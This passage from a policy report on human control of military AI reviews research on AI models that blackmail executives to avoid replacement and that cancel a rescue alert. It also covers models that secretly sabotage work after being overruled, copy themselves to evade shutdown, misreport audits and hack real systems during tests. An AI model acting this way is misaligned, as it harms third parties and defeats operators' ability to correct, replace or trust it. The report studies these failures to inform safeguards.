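The strongest argument against keeping a fallback is that an enemy that puts all its people and computers to immediate use may strike more targets in the first week. A reserve of planners is no use to a force that loses the war in that week. This is a good reason to keep the fallback small and to practise mostly in peacetime, but a weaker reason to have none, because armed forces routinely give up some immediate fighting power to keep something in reserve. The commander who held back six tankers for rescue missions made that kind of choice.

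## Whether a misaligned system would use its position

A headquarters has more reason to keep a fallback if AI systems are likely to exploit the lack of one. That depends on whether current models act against instructions, whether they pressure people to avoid being replaced, and whether they would do either in military use. There is now good evidence that models sometimes overstep their instructions, including on real computer systems. Nearly all the evidence that they pressure people comes from staged tests, and very few researchers have run such tests in a military setting.

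### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic reported what 16 models from several companies did when a fictional company planned to replace them. Each model played an AI agent called Alex, which read and sent the company's email under instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal, and that a new executive would wipe Alex that afternoon and install a successor with the company's new aims. They also showed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten him, but 12 of the 16 tried to blackmail him in more than half of their 100 runs.

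In another version, Alex had no assigned goal, and its successor had the same aims but did the job better.

| Model | Blackmail rate, successor with opposed aims | Blackmail rate, successor with the same aims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

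GPT-4.1 made threats only when its goal was at risk. Claude Opus 4 usually made them even when it faced only replacement, as if it had a stake in staying in service. B represents that stake in the bargaining formula. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a drive for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the emails. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

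Alex's operators gave it its goal, and a headquarters could easily create a similar conflict. A planning system instructed to keep strike numbers up would face a mild version if the commander ordered six tankers held back. Orders against misconduct help only partly. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Another scenario was set at a military contractor, where a supposed rival firm asked the model for confidential defence blueprints. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. The emails in the scenario guaranteed that nobody would shut the model down, so self-preservation can't explain the leaks.

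The most extreme test trapped the executive in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers, though its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

The blackmail scenario was artificial too. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of messages. The results show how models behaved when they had few apparent alternatives, but they are a poor guide to how often a model in ordinary use would be in that position.

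Alex's leverage also differed from that of a battle-management system. Alex could credibly threaten to reveal a secret, but the company could easily do without its work. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a model would exploit its operators' dependence on it.

### How newer models behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 summary, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The full study, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), shows why that result should be interpreted cautiously. They first trained a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included explanations of the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

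Training the model on conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on copies of the test, with about a 28th of the data. It also improved the model's results on a separate audit, which training on copies did not. A model can therefore do well on a well-known test without being much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

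Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

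Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure. In one simulation, an AI agent ran experiments for a team at an AI company and had become the team's de facto technical lead. The project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work while presenting it as legitimate. In one of those runs, it admitted this only after the project lead asked directly whether the work had followed the approved plan. A planning system that flew the reserve tankers while reporting them as parked would be behaving similarly.

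Eleven other models faced the same scenario, and only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Several others often blocked or changed the experiment but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. This is also disobedience, but staff can see it and weigh the harm. Twenty runs are too few to rule out sabotage, since a model that sabotaged its work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of them. The scenario also doesn't rank models fairly, because the researchers developed it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

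Models that check other models' work can also misreport what they find. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview records of an AI refusing its operator's instructions, such as instructions to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had complied. When told that honest answers would help train such refusals away, the model gave the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 17% when the prompt reversed this consequence. With a stricter definition of compliance, the 86% fell to 7%, partly because the model often declined to answer. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer only 11% of the time under the original prompt, though the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. A damage-assessment model with this tendency might falsely report a target as destroyed because it disapproved of a second strike.

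The pressure on people in these simulations was milder than blackmail. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and software blocked its email to outside auditors. The model then gave a frightened junior employee evidence, reminded her of the stakes and helped her write a message to outside researchers, while telling her she didn't have to act. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown but copied its memory files instead. When the operator told it to remove that copy, it made a hidden one. These are single transcripts, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

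Lynch and colleagues also recount a real case of attempted coercion. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent tried to make the rejection more painful for him, though it was not trying to avoid replacement.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic had found three incidents involving its own models, and it added a fourth in September.

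All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises where a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. As is usual in such exercises, they ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted an account at a real company that it mistook for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name.

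The other two models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, though it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible exercise, but the command to stop didn't work, and the model broke into other people's systems instead.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that everything around them was simulated. In September it instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. In the four cases, it found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has also given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate.

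The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case that the finding about concealment doesn't cover. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Recklessness of this kind is a better fit for structural leverage than blackmail is. A planning system could keep flying the reserve tankers without caring about its own survival. It may pursue the strike plan too hard and find reasons why the order to hold the tankers back doesn't apply.

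Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident suggest that explicit orders can restrain a model. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns, and adding a record showing that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. But the model hardly ever asked about permission on its own, so this safeguard works only if someone has foreseen the problem and written the order.

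Anthropic compared models in a simulated exercise that was impossible to complete within the rules, while an automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

Part of the difference probably comes from a choice Anthropic made in training. It made two versions of Mythos 5, one with training on respecting limits, for instance by accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without this training much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the training out a mistake. An armed force that complains that a model gives up too easily may be asking its supplier to make the same choice.

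Milder cases have also occurred outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around restrictions to reach data. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its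 authority and one of whether it reported what it had done.

A commander relies on both qualities when she decides whether to keep a system. The cancellation shows that tests can catch such problems before release. It also shows that a newer model can be worse aligned than the one it would replace, which gives a force a reason to keep an approved version instead of taking every upgrade.

### Language models in wargames

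Wargames mostly test how models treat an enemy, not how they treat their operators. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 making decisions for the nations involved over several turns. All three models chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so the choice of supplier changed the number almost fourfold. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average civilian-casualty score of their strikes rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

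Earlier studies found a similar tendency to escalate. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands, and that stronger reasoning did not remove the risk. All these models are now old and had not been adapted for military use, so the rates of such behavior may not apply to current systems.

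Evidence that a model escalates conflicts doesn't show that it would bargain with its operators. A model that plays a whole country has no commander who might remove it, so it has nothing to negotiate with its own side. Xu and colleagues come closest to testing for bargaining because their models had a supervisor to disobey, but a model that disobeys by launching a strike hasn't asked for anything in return.

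A wargame about leverage would need a commander who can switch the model off and who disagrees with it. Researchers could have a model plan flights, order it to keep six tankers in reserve and then tell it that a replacement is coming. The headquarters would have a practised fallback in half of the runs. If the model resisted the order more when there was no fallback, that would be direct evidence that it responds to its operators' dependence.

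A tendency to escalate could still increase a system's leverage indirectly. Two days without air operations are more dangerous in a wider war, so a planning model that tends to escalate may make itself harder to remove even if it doesn't aim to.

### Misalignment in military systems

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) examines misalignment in military and intelligence work and distinguishes it from ordinary unreliability. As an unreliable targeting system becomes more capable, it makes fewer mistakes, but a misaligned one may get better at hitting the wrong targets.

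Testing may not reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. CNAS describes a game-playing agent that trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. It seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Similarly, in exercises with plenty of aircraft, a planning system that has learned to use every tanker may look just like one that has learned to run a good air campaign, until a commander wants to hold some tankers in reserve.

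CNAS suggests several reasons misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations unlike those in training, and enemies work to create more of them. Training data also includes many stories in which military machines turn on their makers. Companies mostly train their models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need models that will keep secrets, deceive and use violence when someone with authority orders it. Training a model to deceive the enemy must not also teach it to deceive its commander.

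These arguments are plausible, but little research has measured whether a military setting makes models behave worse, as CNAS acknowledges. Kutasov and colleagues offer some indirect support for the point about stories. They reduced misbehaviour by training a model on fiction about admirable AI. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A force that gives its planning system its own name and character might therefore lose some of the benefit of the developer's safety training.

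CNAS recommends exercises in which people play a misaligned model, with the access it would have, and look for ways to do harm without being caught. It also advises agencies that use AI for sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers. In his essay for CNAS, Scharre calls AI "scheming" a new kind of insider threat. The comparison is useful because security staff can limit an insider's access without knowing his motive. It fits less well once the threat is found, because a headquarters can usually replace one officer more easily than the system that plans all its flights.

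### What sceptics get right

Sceptics object that the alarming results come from contrived scenarios. CNAS accepts that the criticism is reasonable but replies that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure. The break-ins answer part of the objection, because they harmed real organisations and nobody had designed them to tempt the models into attacking outsiders. But the models had been told to hack something and lacked their usual safeguards, so the conditions were far from ordinary office work. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can exceed their authority, but almost no evidence that they would threaten an operator.

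The best real-world test of replacing a model in military use supports the sceptics. The Pentagon removed Claude from most of its classified work in 2026, and there is no report that the model resisted. This is weak evidence, since a model that mainly answers analysts' questions may have little opportunity to resist. Rare behaviour could also go unnoticed in tests and still matter when a model is widely used. If 80,000 people each used a model once a day, and it seriously exceeded its authority once in 100,000 uses, it would do so four times every five days on average.

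Another objection is that the models are playing a role. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. This is only partly reassuring, because during the break-ins Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Military planning software may use the same screens for exercises most of the year and then for a war. A model that treats exercises as harmless could easily mistake the first day of the war for another exercise.

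It is unclear what models do when they are confident that a situation is real. Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the scenario was real. In Anthropic's 2026 simulated hacking exercise, by contrast, every model that did severe harm had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The difference may come from newer training or from the tasks, since one involved blackmailing an executive and the other attacking a stranger's computer. It may also arise because models don't report their beliefs accurately. Nobody can yet predict from these results how a model would behave in a real headquarters.

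Sceptics also point out that many military AI systems are narrow. A vision model that draws boxes around vehicles doesn't plan for its future or know that it might be replaced. The 2026 incidents all involved general-purpose language models, so they aren't evidence against this objection. The objection is a good reason not to expect blackmail from a narrow system, but a vision model that has learned to miss a certain kind of launcher can still have structural leverage if the headquarters can't find targets without it.

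The objection also applies to fewer systems as armed forces add language models to their software. Maven has used them alongside its vision models, and the Pentagon's Agent Network project would give AI agents a larger role. Such agents could read messages about their own replacement, as Alex did, while doing work their operators would find hard to take over again.

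## Rules and doctrine meant to keep humans in command

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, covers weapons. It would not apply to a planning system that kept flying six reserve tankers against orders, because neither the software nor a tanker is a weapon. Broader American rules do apply to such a system, but they mostly concern whether people can stop it, rather than whether they could manage without it.

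### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, replaced one from 2012. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This standard is looser than it sounds. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that human judgment here does not mean manual control. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend two hours searching a valley for missile launchers and attacking any it finds. She never sees the launchers it attacks, but she chose the valley, the hours and the kind of target. That may be enough to meet the standard if she had good reason to expect the drone to behave as she intended.

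An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It also criticises the phrase human "in the loop" for suggesting constant supervision, which even ordinary weapons don't get. Yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

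Under the more specific design requirements, the drone must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator what to do. Its controls must show its status clearly and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and analyse any "unanticipated emergent behavior".

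That last phrase is the closest the directive comes to addressing misalignment. Its definition of failure includes an open-ended list of causes, such as human error, coding mistakes, jamming and cyberattacks. A drone that had learned the wrong aim would therefore count as a failure, but the directive doesn't require anyone to check for that specifically. Suppose testers watch the drone hit 50 launchers in 50 trials. If every launcher had a hot engine and nothing else in the valley did, the testers can't tell whether the drone has learned to find launchers or hot engines.

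The most useful provision against leverage is a Pentagon rule that gets little attention. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, tests must have shown that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour they discover later. A commander who can easily repair a fault has little reason to tolerate it, so a weapon that meets this requirement has much less leverage than one that only its maker can fix, and only slowly. But correcting a neural network is harder than editing ordinary code. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model retrained to pass one test may not improve elsewhere, so a drone retrained to ignore one hot lorry may still attack another.

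### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check what the tests have demonstrated. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

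A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Because each version is compared with the approved one rather than the previous one, a long series of small updates should eventually trigger new reviews. But someone has to notice when the updates have added up to a substantial difference, and the organisation that owns the weapon has the most to lose from the delay that new reviews would cause.

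Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews but still have to meet the design and testing requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided they fire at equipment and not people
- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
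- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The second exemption covers missile defence of the kind Patriot provides. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In a 20-second missile attack they have no time to do that, so the supervision would be mostly nominal. There are good reasons for the exemption, since such systems do a narrow job and militaries have long experience with them. But it also means that senior officials give the least attention to some of the weapons that leave operators the least time for a veto.

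In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The requirements for human judgment and testing still apply under a waiver, but senior officials don't check whether the weapon meets them.

Outsiders know little about how often weapons go through the senior review or receive waivers. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review, which could mean that none qualified or that some had waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment on their reviews.

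Congress now gets some of this information. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* that the act requires notification of waivers under the directive. Each notice must give the defence committees a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The duration may be the most valuable item, because a weapon fielded for an emergency can be hard to give up once the emergency ends. If a committee knows the waiver was meant to last six months, it can ask why the weapon is still in use after a year.

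However, the notices cover only waivers. Systems that are exempt from review or fall outside the directive don't need a waiver, so Congress won't learn about them from the notices. The notices also don't have to include an estimate of how a unit would cope if it lost the weapon.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It also excludes mines and unguided munitions, which matter less here.

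The cyber exclusion is awkward because the best evidence of AI models exceeding their authority comes from hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package into a public software repository during a test, would fall outside the directive if an armed force used it to attack enemy networks. Other rules govern American cyber operations, but the Pentagon's most detailed requirements for testing and switching off autonomous systems wouldn't apply.

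The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as tanker aircraft, robot supply boats and drones that only look for targets. If one of these drones mistakenly reports a school bus as a missile launcher, the directive covers the armed aircraft that attacks the bus but not the drone.

Most military AI falls under the last exclusion, because software that plans flights, ranks targets, writes intelligence summaries or orders spare parts is not usually a weapon system. Even software that counts as part of a weapon can be exempt from the senior reviews. Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and prioritize those already selected, as long as the operator decides which to engage. An officer who approves the first 30 names on a ranked list of 40 meets that condition, even if she doesn't know why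 the other ten were ranked last.

### The "governable" principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive repeats them for weapons, but their wording covers the department's AI capabilities in general, so they also apply to planning software.

To make an AI system governable, its designers must make it possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

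The air headquarters with the missing tankers could satisfy this principle and still give its AI system leverage, because the principle covers what people can do to the system but not what they would lose by doing it.

The principle also lacks the directive's senior reviews. Under the principle alone, a programme office can decide that its logistics software is governable enough without the agreement of three senior officials.

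### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it applies to all their AI, not only weapons. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is broader than an off switch, because corrective action can include repairs. It is also demanding if agencies take "outcomes" seriously, because monitoring an intelligence system's outcomes means finding out what the enemy was really doing, which requires sources that don't pass through the system. But the definition doesn't address how much agencies may lose by correcting a system. As with the governable principle,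 the commander could have full controllability as defined and still put up with the fault.

Steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, is closer to what researchers call alignment. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability when money is available. This priority is reasonable because nobody yet has a dependable way to make a capable model pursue only the objectives its operators chose.

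A stronger clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Nor may either one disable, degrade or materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute with Anthropic is the obvious background.

The clause does not name the AI system itself as something that might refuse or interfere. If a vendor's update made the planning system ignore the order about the tankers, the vendor might have violated the rule. But the clause wouldn't apply if the same behaviour came from a tendency the model acquired in training, with no company or enemy involved. The general requirement of controllability would still apply, but it doesn't specify in comparable detail what agencies must prevent.

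The clause could even remove one way of stopping a misaligned system. If a developer discovers during a war that one of its models distorts intelligence reports, but can't disable the model remotely, it has to persuade the government to act. The decision then lies with the people who would lose most by switching the model off. This is probably still the right arrangement, because a company able to disable an army's software could also do so for commercial or political reasons, and an enemy could steal the means to do it. But the government needs a quick way to receive such a warning and someone outside the affected headquarters with the authority to act on it.

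The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, including for "operational imperatives", and must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. These exceptions amount to an official admission that removing a supplier can do too much harm. An agency is most likely to request one where it depends most on the supplier, so the reports, if used this way, could become the government's best list of systems it can't easily replace.

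Other provisions could help more directly. Agencies must revise their procurement so they can quickly bring in models from several vendors, which should shorten T if those models actually get connected to the work. A separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, also due within 90 days, could cover planning and intelligence software that the directive leaves out. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. This keeps responsibility clear, but it leaves a commander who depends on a system to judge how much of its misconduct to accept.

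### The overdue update

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The new version must ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an AI system can't be part of it. The requirement was probably a response to suppliers that restrict military use. But read literally, it would also apply to a system that ignored a commander's order, and the Pentagon could say so in the update.

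There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated it as pending in late July, and nobody seems to have described a new text by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. For now, outsiders can examine only the 2023 version and can't tell what has changed, if anything.

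A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, concerned that a rapid revision might speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, is less worried. He told NOTUS that its drafters wrote the current version to adapt to new technologies, and that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but reliability also makes a system harder to give up.

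Meanwhile the Pentagon is building the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will have to follow the rules. Vincent reports that the plan called for sending guidance to the forces by 4 December and discussing the command's proposed authorities with Congress by the end of the month. If the rules are updated after that, units may already have organised their work around systems that the update restricts.

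### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could put some of these standards into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that accepts autonomous weapons and encourages the Pentagon to make the most of them, while adding detail to the human-judgment standard. Systems would have to:

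- let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them
- include fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor what they are doing
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help with small faults that individual commanders tolerate. If twelve headquarters each report that a fault in the same software does 1 unit of harm a day, someone reading all the reports can see that the total is 12 units a day, which no single commander would have known.

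Records of targeting logic would help reviewers find out why a system ranked a launcher fortieth. They are less useful if the system writes its own explanation, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not match what caused its answer. A log of the data the system received and the rankings it produced is harder to distort, as long as separate software keeps the log.

The Senate draft goes beyond weapons in one respect. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't specify what that judgment involves. The House committee's more direct version would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used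 for Targeting and Planning*.

Neither provision is certain to survive. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. In the summer, after five senators with national security experience had introduced military AI bills, Just Security thought it increasingly likely that the final act would include substantive rules. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was urging Congress to include strong ones, so the question was still open.

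The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the committee will draft policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, including those of artificial general intelligence. The committee could address misalignment across all military uses of AI, which none of the weapons rules does.

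### Nuclear command

Nuclear forces have the strictest rules for keeping people in command, and those rules long predate modern AI. Their designers had to ensure that a weapon would always work when the president ordered its use and would never go off by accident or without authority. Most measures that serve one aim weaken the other, a dilemma known as always/never. A coded lock keeps a thief from arming a warhead, but it can also stop a legitimate crew that hasn't received the code.

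Requiring two people to act together makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but makes a valid order more likely to fail. Suppose two officers act independently, and each would fail to carry out a valid order one time in 100 and would launch without an order one time in 100,000. Requiring both to act raises the chance that a valid order fails from 1% to about 2%, and cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to one in 10 billion. Two copies of the same AI model would not be independent, so replacing the officers with them could lose most of that protection.

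Several governments have promised to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision. The 2025 defence act also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

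The word "informing" matters most here because it extends the commitment to the information a president receives beforehand, while nearly every other rule begins when somebody is about to use force. The commitment isn't very secure, however. The Biden administration repeated it in 2024 guidance on national security AI, but NSPM-11 rescinded both that guidance and the memorandum it accompanied. This shows how easily one president can withdraw another's rules, though not that American policy on nuclear weapons has changed. The Senate's defence bill would be harder to undo. It would categorically prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

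AI is most likely to affect the decision through warnings of an attack. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. For this reason, American warning doctrine relies on two physically different kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that later detect the missile itself. If one AI model combined both and officers saw only its conclusion, a single error could look like confirmation from both sensors. A direct line from each sensor to a human crew preserves the check, even if an AI model also assesses the data.

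Using AI in planning is a less obvious risk. A president facing an attack may have only minutes to choose among options that staff prepared years earlier. If AI helped write those options, it could narrow the president's choice without having any part in the launch order. Shanahan's worry about neighbouring systems, that AI could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it, also applies to planning. A ban on machines making the launch decision would not prevent AI from narrowing the options or shaping leaders' beliefs.

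Nuclear command is still the best example of a force that prepares for the loss of its own systems. It keeps several separate ways of sending an order, some deliberately simple, and crews practise using them. This is expensive, and it suits weapons that sit unused on a normal day, when slow procedures do little harm. An air headquarters can't have two officers approve each of several hundred flights, but it could copy the separate communications and regular drills.

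### British, NATO and Chinese positions

American allies use different words for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations in use among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", this leaves a great deal to whoever decides what the context requires. A broader Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, including software that isn't part of a weapon, and requires senior officials to take responsibility for it. The directive would apply to a faulty planning system at a British headquarters, but it would not by itself provide staff to do the planning instead.

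NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Its principle of governability is close to the Pentagon's and also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. NATO can't enforce the principles as law, and members apply them through their own rules. The alliance has since bought its own version of Maven for its command headquarters, so it has a practical reason to work out what deactivating such a system would involve.

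China takes a narrower approach in its public diplomacy. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal weapons that operate without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify, because armies have little use for a weapon they can't stop. Still, the conditions about stopping and learning describe a machine escaping its operators more directly than the American directive does. China also said that people should be able to suspend acceptable autonomous weapons at any time. There is too little public evidence to judge how the Chinese military applies any of this, particularly in planning and intelligence.

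### The decision-support gap

The table compares what each safeguard covers. "Speed" means cases where people have only seconds or minutes to decide, and "removal" means whether the safeguard makes it easier to do without a faulty system. The 2027 provisions are drafts.

| Safeguard | Targeting | Intelligence | Logistics | Speed | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons only | No | No | Partly; many fast defences skip senior review | Off switch and quick reprogramming, for weapons |
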